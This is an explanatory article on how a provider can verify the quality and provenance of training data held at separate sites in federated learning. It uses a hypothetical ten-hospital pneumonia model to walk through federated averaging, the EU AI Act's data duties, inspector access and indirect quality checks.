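# Verifying the quality and provenance of training data that is never centralised

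## Training a model on data that stays where it is

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate parties, without bringing the data together. A machine-learning model is a large set of numbers, its parameters, which a training program adjusts step by step until the model's outputs on known examples are close to the right answers. Ordinarily, a developer first copies all the examples into one data centre. In federated learning, the developer sends the model to the parties that hold the data, and each party trains it on site and returns only the changed parameters. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the approach in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with the private messages and photos on phones in mind. Hospitals and banks have since adopted it, often because privacy law stops them from sharing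 records.

A developer who uses federated learning cannot open the data files, count the duplicates or ask who labelled them, as they could if the data were in one place. Under the EU's AI Act, responsibility for the model still falls on the provider, the party that develops an AI system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider has to vouch for the quality of data it has never seen (whether the records are correct and suit the purpose) and for their provenance (where they came from, who collected them and why).

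### Ten hospitals

In a hypothetical case, ten hospitals agree to train a model that flags pneumonia on chest X-rays. A company runs the training and will sell the model under its own name, so it is the provider. Together the hospitals hold 100,000 images, each labelled "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia".

| Hospital | Images | Share of all images | State of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40,000 | 0.40 | Sound |
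| B, D, E, F | 8,000 each | 0.08 each | Sound |
| C | 8,000 | 0.08 | 5% of labels wrong, through carelessness |
| G | 5,000 | 0.05 | Records altered on purpose |
| H, I | 5,000 each | 0.05 each | Sound |
| J | 5,000 | 0.05 | Honest, but unusual patients and older scanners |

The company does not have the last column. C's mistakes come to 400 images, or 0.4% of the total.

### One round of training

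Training proceeds in rounds. The European Union (2025), in its *TechDispatch on Federated Learning*, breaks the process into much the same steps as these:

1. The company sends the current model to the hospitals.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own images, for an agreed number of passes through them.
3. Each hospital sends back its new parameters, or the difference between the new ones and the old. That difference is the hospital's update.
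4. The company combines what it has received into one model.
5. It sends the combined model out again, and the cycle repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until the model performs well enough.

A site is a participant that holds data and trains the model locally. The coordinator sends out the model and combines the sites' updates. Many papers call these the client and the server.

### Federated averaging

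After step 3 the company has ten versions of the model and needs one. The standard method, which McMahan and colleagues called federated averaging, takes the mean of the ten and counts each site in proportion to its number of records:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $w_{t+1}$ is the new shared model after round $t$, $K$ is the number of sites, $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is site $k$'s model after local training, $n_k$ is the number of records at site $k$, and $n$ is the total across all sites. The fraction $n_k/n$ is the share in the table, which is 0.40 for A, 0.08 for each of B to F, and 0.05 for each of G to J. Because the shares add up to one, the coordinator gets the same result by adding the weighted updates to the old model.

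The coordinator does this separately for every parameter. If a parameter starts the round at 0.50, nine hospitals return 0.60 and G returns 0.20, the new value is 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.58, slightly below what the nine returned. If A had returned 0.20 and everyone else 0.60, the new value would be 0.60 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.44, so one large site would have lowered a parameter that the nine others raised.

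The weights follow from the aim of the training, which is a low average error over all 100,000 images. Write $F_k(w)$ for the average error of model $w$ on site $k$'s images. The average error over everything is then

$$f(w) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, F_k(w)$$

If each hospital takes a single training step computed over all of its images, the weighted average of the ten results is exactly the model that the company would have reached by taking the same step on the pooled images. In that special case, leaving the data in place does not reduce accuracy. C's wrong labels and G's altered records also affect the model exactly as much as they would have in a pool, but somebody could have searched a pool for them.

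Taking one step per round is slow because every round requires sending the whole model out and back. McMahan and colleagues therefore let each site take many steps in each round, which reduced the number of rounds needed by a factor of 10 to 100. With batches of 50 images and one pass through the data, A takes 800 steps per round and G takes 100. The result no longer exactly matches pooled training, and in principle the average of two neural networks can be arbitrarily bad. McMahan and colleagues tested this with two small models that read handwritten digits, each trained on a different set of 600 images. When the two began from different random parameters, their average performed badly. When they began from the same parameters, the average had a much lower error on the full training set than either model alone. This is why every site is sent the same model at the start of each round.

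It is less clear how well the method copes with heterogeneous data, meaning data whose make-up differs from site to site (many papers call it "non-IID"). McMahan and colleagues found the method robust to such data in their experiments. *Safeguarding biomedical AI*, a 2026 review of privacy techniques, reports that federated averaging is still the baseline in biomedicine but performs worse on heterogeneous data. It also describes variants that are meant to make it more stable, such as FedProx, which penalises a site's model for drifting far from the shared one. The problem matters for hospital J, whose images have good reasons to pull the parameters in a different direction from the other hospitals' images.

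### Kinds of federation

The ten hospitals are an example of cross-silo federated learning, in which a few institutions each hold a lot of data. *Scalability and Performance Evaluation of Federated Learning Frameworks* (2026) gives the usual number of participants as two to a hundred, all expected to take part throughout. In cross-device federated learning, the participants are phones, watches and other devices, potentially millions of them, and each holds only the data its user has generated. The coordinator picks a random fraction of them for each round, and many drop out.

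The difference matters for verification because an institution can be identified and held to a contract. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people who had worked on cross-silo projects, many of them in healthcare or finance. All of the projects relied on legal contracts between organisations that already had a relationship, with terms covering the training protocol, the data expected and the penalties for breach. Kuo and colleagues point out that a contract does not prevent an attack but lets the other parties retaliate afterwards, which has so far been enough for them to go ahead. They also found that federations tend to form among organisations of similar size, because sites with little data gain most from the shared model and larger ones resent this. A federation in which one hospital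 holds 40% of the images would probably have required some negotiation.

Federations also differ in how they divide the data. In horizontal federated learning, the sites hold the same kind of information about different people, as the ten hospitals do. In vertical federated learning, they hold different information about the same people. For example, a hospital might have a patient's scans and an insurer the same patient's claims. Vertical training can't begin until the sites have matched individuals across their datasets, and the federated averaging described above does not apply to it, because the sites are not training copies of one model on similar records.

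In every deployment that Kuo and colleagues heard about, a single trusted party combined the updates, usually the member that led the consortium. According to *Federated learning frameworks*, a 2026 article on biomedical research, this can happen on an independent machine or at one of the sites. Sites can also do without a coordinator and send their parameters directly to one another. Jung's textbook *Federated Learning* (2026) covers this more general case, a network whose nodes are devices with local data and whose links show which devices can communicate or have similar data. Peer-to-peer exchange removes the single point of failure, but it also removes the one party placed to compare all the updates, which makes the result harder to vouch for.

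Several hospital federations were operating in 2026. One was DataTools4Heart, an EU-funded project described in ICT&health's September article *European hospitals test federated cardiology data platform*. It was testing its platform on real patient records at seven hospitals, in the Netherlands, Sweden, the United Kingdom, Italy, Spain, the Czech Republic and Romania. The platform trains cardiology models and uses language software to extract information from doctors' notes. The real records had missing values and inconsistent coding, so the team had to change its data-loading tools to catch such errors earlier.

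A second project comes close to the invented case. *KI in der Kindermedizin* (2026), a release from the German science news service idw, reports that an international team adapted an X-ray model built on adult patients to newborns, using nearly 3,000 images from 30 neonatal intensive care units in 20 countries. The model checks whether a breathing tube is in the right place, and its average error fell from 4.30 cm to 0.67 cm. The team trained it on one hospital's data after another, rather than in the parallel rounds described above. Each unit contributed only about 100 images on average, so a handful of bad ones would be a noticeable share of a hospital's data.

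### Borrowed machines, public data

"Decentralised training" can also mean training on public data with scattered computers, which is easy to confuse with federated learning. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments), nearly all of it public web text, using machines that anyone with the right hardware could contribute. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) similarly trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters over 40 days, using 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards. No participant ever held the complete model.

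Although the participants in these projects are strangers, checking their work is much easier in one respect, because the validator also has the training text. The Covenant-72B project assigns each participant a portion of the text. A validator program applies each participant's update to the model and measures the change in error on a sample of the assigned text and on a sample of other text. If the update helps more on the other text, the participant gets a negative score, since it probably did not train on its assigned portion.

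The company in the hospital case has no copy of C's images, so it cannot run the same test. It could test each update on its own X-rays, but a poor result would be hard to interpret. J's update might do badly simply because the company's X-rays come from newer scanners.

### What the coordinator sees

In Flower, a software framework for federated learning, the coordinator's code chooses the sites, sets the configuration and combines the updates, according to *Flower Hub* (2026). What comes back from a site, as *On-device Federated Learning with Flower* (2021) sets out, is either new parameters (or gradients, the raw directions of change) or the results of an evaluation, with some metadata attached. For the ten hospitals, then, the company receives:

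- an update from each hospital in each round;
- the number of images that each hospital declares;
- whatever statistics the hospitals report, such as the model's accuracy on their own test images or the share of their patients with pneumonia.

The company does not receive the images or the labels. It also does not learn how a hospital cleaned its data, whether a radiologist assigned the labels or a program extracted them from old reports, or which images somebody left out. A hospital that dropped every blurred scan would have a tidier but less useful dataset, and the company could not tell this from the hospital's count of 8,000. The company can tell each hospital to make one pass through the data, but it has only the hospital's word that this happened.

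The declared count deserves particular suspicion because it goes straight into the averaging formula, so a client can raise its own weight by changing that one number. If G declares 20,000 images when it has 5,000, the total rises to 115,000 and G's weight more than triples, from 0.05 to about 0.17, while A's falls from 0.40 to about 0.35.

The updates are better evidence because they do depend on the data, but they are ambiguous. Suppose G and J both return 0.20 for the parameter where the other eight return 0.60. One has tampered with its records and the other treats patients the rest rarely see, yet their values for that parameter are identical. C may be even harder to spot, since 95% of its labels are right and its update probably resembles B's. Ellrott, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, warn that systematic differences between sites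 can be subtle and hard to quantify when the data are distributed. In their view, federated learning shifts risk and accountability without eliminating either.

Coordinators often know less about the data than one would expect. Kuo and colleagues interviewed a researcher who was building a fraud detector for a company. The company would not disclose its fraud rate, so the researcher had to use common industry figures.

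McMahan and colleagues did not address this problem in the founding paper. They acknowledged that the sites need some trust in the coordinator, but they left sites that send corrupted updates outside the scope of their work. They also thought the method best suited to tasks where the labels arise without extra work. When someone types a message on a phone, the words they type are the labels for a program that predicts the next word. An X-ray has no label until a person reads it, and C went wrong in that reading.

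An attacker can also sometimes infer things about individual records from the updates, so some federations hide each participant's update even from the coordinator. The coordinator then has less information than the company does here.

### Hashes, proofs and trusted hardware

Three technical tools could give a coordinator some assurance about data it cannot see. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Changing one pixel gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one. A commitment uses a hash to fix a dataset in advance. C would send the company the hash of its 8,000 images before training starts, normally with a secret random number mixed in so that outsiders cannot test guesses about the contents. After that, C could not swap an image and still match the hash.

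A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement about hidden data is true while revealing nothing else about the data. For example, G could prove that its update came from running the agreed training program on the images it had committed to, and the company could check the proof without receiving the images. If G had altered the images before committing to them, the proof would still be valid.

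Trusted hardware is a processor with a sealed area that even the machine's owner cannot read or tamper with while a program runs in it. The chip can sign a statement, called an attestation, of which program ran there. The company can rely on that statement as far as it trusts the chip's manufacturer.

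## What the law requires a provider to show about training data

In the European Union, the company behind the pneumonia model will have to comply with the AI Act, a 2024 regulation that places its heaviest duties on AI systems classed as high-risk. Most of its training data duties are in Article 10. Bürgler (2025), in *Federated Learning: a Tangible Solution for GDPR Compliance?*, argues that the Act's drafters mainly had centralised training in mind. The Act therefore fits federated training awkwardly, and the first difficulty is deciding who is responsible for which duties.

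### Who the provider is

In the hospital case, the company is the provider. The definition in Article 3, reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act*, covers both placing a system on the market and putting it into service under one's own name, with or without charge.

A hospital that only returns updates has helped develop the model but has put nothing on the market, so on a plain reading it is not a provider. If it later uses the finished product on patients, it becomes a deployer, which has fewer duties.

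Woisetschläger, Mertel and colleagues (2024) argue in *Federated Learning and AI Regulation in the European Union* that the coordinator and the sites could each count as a provider, because the coordinator controls the model and the sites control the data. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, parties that decide together why and how to process personal data are joint controllers and share the responsibility. The AI Act has no equivalent for providers. Woisetschläger and colleagues conclude that "provider" has to be read narrowly, in light of the term's purpose, so that it covers only the coordinator, which then bears full responsibility, including for Article 10.

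The definition leads to the same result more directly for the ten hospitals, because only the company puts its name on the product. The case is harder if there is no company and the hospitals train the model themselves, each using it on its own patients. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, so each hospital might be a provider. The hospitals might still escape the high-risk rules. The law firm Hogan Lovells reproduces a table from official EU guidance in which devices that a hospital makes for itself do not count as high-risk. reuschlaw's *Interplay between MDR/IVDR and AIA in AI-assisted medical devices (MDAI)* adds that such devices must still meet certain conditions. One condition in the Medical Device Regulation is that the hospital does not transfer the device to another legal entity, which ten separate hospitals sharing one model would struggle to meet.

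A coordinator that is solely responsible must answer for things it does not control. Woisetschläger and colleagues want to narrow this gap between responsibility and control with technical tools and with standard terms that oblige the sites to report what the AI Act requires. They also point out that giving the sites detailed instructions may change who counts as the controller under the GDPR. A controller decides the purposes and means of processing, while a processor handles data on the controller's instructions. If the company gives the hospitals detailed instructions about their training data to satisfy Article 10 of the AI Act, it may become the controller and the hospitals processors. The company would then owe duties to patients whose images it has never held.

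The Act already requires some contracts of this kind. Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI model, tools, services, components or processes for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, made breaches of this clause punishable by fines.

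The clause may not cover the ten hospitals, since its list does not include data. But an update is in effect a locally trained model, and local training looks like a service, so the company would be unwise to rely on the omission. The fines apply to "providers and operators", and a hospital that only supplies updates is neither, so the company is the one at risk if the agreement is missing.

### What Article 10 covers

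The European Commission's *Article 10*, an online edition that includes the July amendments, covers three kinds of data. Training data determine the model's parameters, validation data help the developer choose settings, and testing data provide an independent check before sale. The company can handle testing data in the ordinary way, for example by buying 3,000 X-rays from hospitals outside the federation and paying two radiologists to label every one. The 100,000 training images are harder to handle, as are any validation images that stay at the hospitals.

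Paragraph 2 lists eight matters that the provider's data governance must address. Paragraphs 3 and 4 set out what the data themselves must be like. Together they fall into five groups:

| Group | What Article 10 covers | Who has the facts in the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Collection process, source and, for personal data, the original purpose | The hospitals |
| Preparation | Design choices, labelling, cleaning and similar steps; assumptions about what the data measure | The company for design choices, the hospitals for the rest |
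| Quality | Availability, quantity and suitability; relevance, representativeness, errors and completeness; fit with the setting of use | The hospitals for their records, the company for where it will sell |
| Bias | Examination for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause unlawful discrimination; measures against them | Nobody, until somebody compares the hospitals |
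| Gaps | Shortcomings that prevent compliance, and ways to address them | The company, if the hospitals report honestly |

The requirements on data origin are the easiest to document from a distance, because each hospital knows that it took the X-rays to diagnose patients and can state this in writing.

Preparation is harder, partly because of the duty about assumptions. At one hospital the label "pneumonia" may record what a radiologist saw in the image, while at another it may come from a discharge code that a doctor entered after blood tests. The company has to know which, because the same label can stand for two different findings.

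The examination for bias has to pay particular attention to systems whose outputs affect their later inputs. This could easily happen here. If radiologists at the ten hospitals see the model's flag before they write their own label, later rounds will train the model partly on its own earlier outputs. The company would have to ask about this, since nothing in an update would reveal it. (A separate provision, Article 4a, lets providers process sensitive data such as ethnicity to look for bias, under strict conditions.)

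The data must be relevant without qualification, but they need only be "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". C's 400 wrong labels therefore put the company in breach only if it did not do what it could to find and correct them. A second reader checking 200 of C's images at random would find about ten wrong labels, so a company that never arranged such a check would find it hard to argue that it had done what it could.

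The nearest US equivalent is the Food and Drug Administration's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. It recommends that manufacturers describe in their marketing submissions how they collected, cleaned and labelled their data and how well the data represent the intended patients.

### Ten datasets taken together

The last sentence of paragraph 3 helps a federation a great deal, because it allows data sets to have the required qualities either individually or in combination. J's images, with their unusual patients and older scanners, would not represent Europe's hospitals on their own, and neither would A's, but the company may rely on all ten sets together.

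The company still has to know what the combined data contains. Suppose that 20% of the hospitals it hopes to sell to use older scanners, but that hospital J is the only one in the federation that does, so 5% of the training images come from older scanners. The company can find out whether 5% is enough by testing the model on such images. It can calculate the 5% from the counts that the hospitals report, without seeing any X-rays.

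If the company leaves J out because J's updates look strange, the share falls to zero. The company therefore has a legal reason, as well as a scientific one, to find out why a site is different before excluding it. Paragraph 4 adds another legal reason, because it requires the data to take account of the geographical and clinical settings in which the provider intends the system to be used.

The wording of the combination rule also covers errors, so the company could argue that the relevant error rate is the federation's 0.4% rather than C's 5%. I would not rely on that argument without knowing which images have the wrong labels. If C supplied 800 of the federation's 1,000 images of children, and 200 of its 400 errors were among them, a fifth of the labels for children would be wrong.

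### Algorithms brought to the data

The Act also describes federated learning, though not by name, in recital 69. The recital lists measures that can help providers comply with data protection principles, including anonymisation, encryption, and technology that brings algorithms to the data so that training needs no transfer or copying of the raw data.

The passage ends with the proviso that all this is "without prejudice to the requirements on data governance". Bürgler quotes the endorsement but not the proviso, which matters at least as much to the company. Federated training counts in the company's favour under data protection law but does not release it from Article 10.

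*Recital 67* is somewhat more lenient. It says that the requirement for data to be complete and free of errors as far as possible should not affect the use of privacy-preserving techniques. Providers may also use third parties that offer certified compliance services, including checks on data governance and dataset integrity.

Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot create an exemption that the articles lack. On a close reading, the two recitals are compatible. The concession in recital 67 concerns errors and completeness, which the article already qualifies with "to the best extent possible". It does not cover the duties on origin, preparation, bias and gaps.

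### When the duties begin

None of this binds the company yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most systems and a year later for AI in regulated products. Standards and national authorities were not ready in time, and the July regulation set new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices, where those laws call for an outside assessment.

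The X-ray model belongs in the second group. It is a medical device because it helps diagnose disease, and diagnostic software generally falls into class IIa or higher. In the table that Hogan Lovells reproduces, every device in those classes is high-risk under Article 6(1), the route for regulated products. The high-risk requirements therefore apply to the company from 2 August 2028. *PoCoFL* (2026), a proposal for checking federated training against legal policies, gives the same date for medical devices.

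Bürgler places healthcare applications under Annex III, which is right for some of them, including systems that triage emergency patients. If the company also marketed its model for triage, both routes would apply. Under the July regulation, such a system follows the assessment procedure for devices, but the regulation has no express rule about which date applies. A cautious company would prepare for the earlier date.

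If the company lawfully sells its first copy in July 2028, the high-risk rules will not apply to that model, including copies sold later, until its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The regulation does not settle whether new training counts as a significant change of design, which a federation that retrains its model every few months would need to know.

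The company may never have to comply with Article 10 in its present form. One reason is that the July regulation requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where existing product law already gives equivalent protection, so that the matching duties in the AI Act can be limited. Article 10 is one of the articles the Commission may limit.

A separate proposal from December 2025 would revise the medical device rules. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*, it would move medical devices to Section B of Annex I, the part of the AI Act's list of product laws where the high-risk requirements do not apply. The Commission could still adopt specific rules for them later. Hogan Lovells describes the change as disruptive and says it would leave very few provisions of the Act in force for medical devices. The July regulation moved only machinery to Section B.

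The proposal was still pending in late 2026. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's text. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the full Parliament would vote in December. The national governments would also have to agree before the law changed. If they do, and the final text keeps the move to Section B, Article 10 will no longer bind the company directly. It would still bind a group of banks that trained a credit-scoring model in the same way.

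### Giving inspectors access

Article 74(12), published by the European Commission in *Article 74*, currently entitles market surveillance authorities to "full access by providers" to the training, validation and testing data. These authorities are the national bodies that police products after they go on sale. For a medical device, the authority is normally the one that already supervises devices. Authorities can access only what they need for their task, and can do so remotely, through a programming interface or similar tools, where that is appropriate and secure.

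Notified bodies have a similar right before the product goes on sale. These are independent organisations that member states designate to assess products. Their powers are in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, and the July regulation applies several of them to medical devices:

- full access to the datasets, including remotely, where relevant and necessary (point 4.3);
- further evidence or tests from the provider, and the notified body's own tests if those do not satisfy it (point 4.4);
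- access to the model and its parameters, on a reasoned request, once other reasonable means have failed (point 4.5);
- access to the premises where design, development and testing take place (point 5.2).

Under Annex VII, if the training data do not meet the requirements, the provider has to retrain the system before it can apply for a new assessment. In a federation, the provider has to ask the hospitals to run the rounds again, with C's labels corrected or C left out. Bürgler mentions research on making a federated model "unlearn" a whole site, which would take less work. But the annex requires retraining, and a notified body might not accept a substitute.

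Article 74 is written as if the provider can grant access, but the company cannot open a hospital's server to an official by its own decision. The only way I can see for it to meet the duty is to have each hospital agree, before the first training round, to let a notified body or authority examine its images on request.

The provision for remote access suits training data that stays in separate hospitals. Suppose a notified body asks to check 300 images from each hospital. Every hospital opens a viewer on its own server, with patients' names removed and downloads disabled. The assessor logs in and compares each label with a radiologist's reading. No image leaves a hospital, and the company sees none. At hospital C, the assessor would expect to find about 15 wrong labels. Hospital G's altered records might pass, because the assessor would see the altered versions.

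An interface that gave only totals and averages from the hospitals' data might not satisfy the Act, which treats remote tools as a way of giving full access. An authority that needed to see individual images could reasonably object. But the authority is entitled only to what it needs, and for many questions, such as the share of children in the data, a total would be enough.

Even with good contracts, several problems remain:

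- **Data protection.** The hospitals need a legal basis for showing patients' images to an outsider. Team-NB's *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a position paper from the association of notified bodies for medical devices, speaks of "GDPR-compliant access" to manufacturers' datasets. It also expects that notified bodies will sometimes need independent datasets for extra tests. In a federation, those would be a useful supplement, though they would not show what the model was trained on.
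- **Changing records.** The right of access covers the datasets that the developer used. Hospitals correct and delete records all the time, and the GDPR requires them to erase personal data that they no longer need. Unless each hospital keeps a fixed copy of its training set, there may be nothing left to inspect.
- **Refusal.** If A refuses access after training, the company can sue for breach of contract, but it still cannot give the authority what it asked for. It might refuse to admit any hospital that won't sign an access clause. That is easy to say about G and expensive if the hospital is A, with 40% of the images.

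The position is much worse for phones, because nobody could expect an authority to inspect training data that is spread across a million handsets and that users will have largely deleted. Woisetschläger and colleagues think participants in such cross-device systems can take on practically no responsibility. They recommend a sealed program on each device and strict terms of service. They think institutions such as hospitals could take on part of the work in cross-silo federations, since these institutions already keep careful records and are strongly committed to compliance.

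### Can a federated provider comply at all?

These difficulties suggest a simple argument that federated training of a high-risk system is unlawful by design:

1. The provider cannot see the training data.
2. A provider that cannot see data cannot examine them.
3. A provider that has not examined its data cannot comply with Article 10.

The company does not see the images in the normal course of training, but the hospitals and the company chose this arrangement and could add exceptions to it. Nothing in the AI Act prevents C from letting a radiologist who works for the company look at a sample on C's premises, under a duty of confidentiality, if data protection and medical secrecy law allow it. With phones, it is close to literally true that the company cannot see the data.

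I think a provider that cannot see the training data can still have it examined. Article 10 requires datasets to be subject to appropriate data governance practices, including an examination for bias. It does not require the provider's own staff to do the examination, or anyone to collect the records in one place first. C's radiologists could do it by following the company's written protocol, or a certified third party could do it, an option mentioned in recital 67. The company could also send each hospital a program that counts wrong predictions by age and sex and returns only the counts.

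*Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees* (2026) goes further. It claims that its cryptographic system, CryptoFair-FL, makes the bias examination in Article 10 possible without centralising sensitive data, for up to about 100 institutions. This is the developers' own view of the law, and no authority has endorsed it. Measuring whether a model treats groups fairly also does not necessarily identify what is wrong with the data. The counts might show that the model misses more cases in children without revealing that C mislabelled their scans.

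A provider must examine its data to comply with Article 10, and nothing in the article excuses a provider because examination is inconvenient. The qualifiers affect how thorough the examination has to be. Governance practices must be "appropriate for the intended purpose", and the purpose here is to detect a disease that can kill, so the company needs a more thorough examination. A federation that predicts the next word on a phone could comply with a much less thorough one.

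The phrase "to the best extent possible" is more ambiguous. The company will want it to mean the best possible within a federated set-up, and recital 67 gives that reading some support. An authority could answer that the company chose the set-up, and that visits, third-party checks and sample reviews were also possible. I find the authority's reading more convincing, mainly because of the proviso in recital 69, which would have little effect if a provider could lower the standard by choosing not to see the data.

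Woisetschläger and colleagues say that somebody must evaluate any data used in training for potential bias or adversarial content, and that existing methods for encouraging honest participation fall short of the audit the Act requires. This is stricter than paragraph 2, which refers to biases "likely to affect" health, safety or rights and not to every record. Their point about tampering, which they describe as an open problem, is stronger. If G alters its images before anyone examines them, G's report, the third party's certificate and the company's counts may all be wrong.

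The more serious problem is proof, because Article 11 requires technical documentation that demonstrates compliance and gives authorities the information they need to assess it. A hospital can examine its data thoroughly and still give the company only a signed form as evidence. Both C and G would sign that form, C in good faith. Stronger technical evidence helps only up to a point. *PoCoFL* states that its own method shows compliance only relative to the policy somebody selected, and that a proof alone does not make a deployment lawful.

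Bürgler accepts that data quality and bias in federated learning have to be addressed with indirect methods, and finds it unclear whether current techniques are robust enough for Article 10. He wants regulators to interpret the Act's requirements flexibly or, failing that, to create a dedicated framework for federated learning. The July regulation did neither. It amended the first and last paragraphs of Article 10 and deleted paragraph 5, moving its subject to Article 4a, but left the data requirements in paragraphs 2 to 4 unchanged.

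A separate framework seems unnecessary to me because the existing wording is so flexible. But providers need to know what evidence an authority will accept from a site it may never visit. The Commission could answer this in the guidelines it has to issue on applying Articles 8 to 15.

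## Checking data quality at sites the coordinator cannot see

Data quality is the degree to which data meet the requirements of their intended purpose. The EU's data protection supervisor and Spain's data protection authority took this definition from an international standard, ISO/IEC 25012, for their paper on federated learning. They concluded that a training dataset is good enough if a developer can use it to build a system that performs as required.

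On this definition, the same records can be good for one purpose and poor for another. J's images help a company that wants to sell to hospitals with older scanners but do little for one that doesn't. Wang, Irion and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* that a diagnostic system may need accuracy and completeness most, while a recommendation system may care more about how recent its data are.

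The standard divides quality into dimensions, five of which matter most here:

| Dimension | Meaning | A possible fault among the ten hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The records match reality | C labels healthy lungs "pneumonia" |
| Completeness | Nothing the purpose needs is missing | A hospital drops every blurred scan |
| Consistency | Records do not contradict one another | Two hospitals label the same X-ray differently |
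| Currentness | The data are the right age for the use | A hospital sends only images from scanners it has since replaced |
| Credibility | There is reason to believe the source | Nobody knows who assigned the labels |

Accuracy in this sense differs from the GDPR's accuracy principle, which protects the person a record describes by requiring personal data to be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date". If a hospital shifts every patient's date of birth by a few weeks to make patients harder to identify, the dates become false, but this will hardly affect a pneumonia model that uses age in years. Conversely, an X-ray can be filed under the right patient with the right date and still be too dark to learn from.

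### What the coordinator loses

A developer with a central pool can check each source separately, reject the weak ones, then combine the rest and compare records across sources. In a federation, according to the European Union paper, the coordinator cannot compare sources or check the training data as a whole, and it may struggle to judge whether a source is credible. If hospitals D and E hold the same X-ray with opposite labels, a simple search of a pool would find the conflict, but in the federation neither hospital knows that the other has the image.

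The paper lists three indirect methods of checking data quality. The coordinator can ask each site for statistics about its data, measure how each site's update affects the model, or measure how far each site's model moves during training. A useful method would flag site C, whose labels are wrong, but not site J.

### Statistics about the local data

The company could ask each hospital what share of its images show pneumonia. Suppose that 20% of C's patients have pneumonia, or 1,600 of 8,000. If C mislabels 5% of the sick patients and 5% of the healthy ones, it marks 80 sick patients as healthy and 320 healthy patients as sick. It reports 1,840 cases, or 23%. Hospitals differ by more than three percentage points for ordinary reasons, so the company would have no reason to question the figure.

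J would stand out because its patients' ages, its scanners and its share of pneumonia cases may all be unusual. The European Union paper suggests that more statistical similarity gives the coordinator more assurance, though only "to a certain extent". A company that weighted the hospitals by similarity would give J less weight and leave C's weight unchanged.

Statistics are more useful when they describe the labels. In *Real-world federated learning in radiology*, Bujotzek, Akünal and colleagues (2024) trained a model at six German university hospitals to outline damaged areas on lung CT scans. At three hospitals, readers drew the outlines by hand, and at the other three they corrected outlines drawn by software. The researchers counted the separate patches in each hospital's outlines and found many more at the hospitals that started with software. The count revealed a difference in labelling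 without anyone comparing scans across hospitals, but it could not show which outlines were better.

### Effect on the model

The second method is to add a site's update to the shared model and test whether the model then performs better on labelled images. The European Union paper treats an improvement as evidence that the site trained on good data.

C would probably pass, because its 7,600 correct labels help the model more than its 400 wrong ones harm it. The test measures whether a hospital is worth including, and C is, even though the company would still want to correct the wrong labels.

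J's result depends on the test images. Suppose that J's update makes the model right on an extra 10% of images from older scanners and wrong on an extra 1% of the others. The company tests it on 3,000 images:

- If 5% come from older scanners, the model gains 15 images and loses about 29, so J appears to do harm.
- If 20% do, which is the share among the hospitals the company hopes to sell to, the model gains 60 and loses 24, so J appears to help.

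The company therefore has to match the test images to its intended market before it judges any hospital. These images also have to be separate from the ones it bought for the final test, because that test would no longer be independent if the company had used it to pick hospitals.

### Distance between models

The third method needs no test images. The coordinator calculates how far site $k$'s model has moved from the shared model it received:

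$$d_k = \lVert w_{t+1}^{k} - w_t \rVert$$

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the parameters. With a single parameter, this is the size of the change. In the earlier example, the parameter starts at 0.50, G and J return 0.20, and the other eight return 0.60. The distance is therefore 0.30 for G and J and 0.10 for the others, including C.

The European Union paper reports disagreement about how to interpret such distances. Where sites hold similar data, some researchers take a larger distance as a sign of better data, since the model has apparently learned more. Others have found that the opposite may hold for heterogeneous data. G and J are the two best hospitals in the federation under the first interpretation and the two worst under the second, while C is unremarkable under both.

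The method confuses C and J because distance measures how much a site's data differ from what the model has already learned, whatever the reason. J's images all differ in much the same way, so their effects on the parameters add up. C's careless errors go in both directions, so their effects partly cancel out. Distance also depends on how long a site trains. A takes 800 steps per round and J takes 100, so A's parameters may move further just because it has more images.

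### Checks that run at the site

The company can learn more if it sends each hospital a program that examines the records there and returns only the results. Medical research networks have worked this way for years. They need a common data format first, because a program that looks for "F" in a column called "sex" fails at a hospital that writes "2" in a column called "gender".

The US Food and Drug Administration uses a network called Sentinel to study the safety of medicines. Its data partners, mostly insurers and healthcare organisations, keep their own records, which covered more than 371 million patient identifiers in April 2024. The Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Works* sets out the routine for each delivery of new data:

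1. The partner converts its records into the common format.
2. The Sentinel Operations Center sends the partner a checking program.
3. The partner runs it. The program looks first for missing values, variables or tables, then for contradictions between tables.
4. The partner explains any problems and returns its explanation with the results.
5. The center's staff compare the results with the partner's previous delivery and send back questions, which the partner must answer before the center approves the data.

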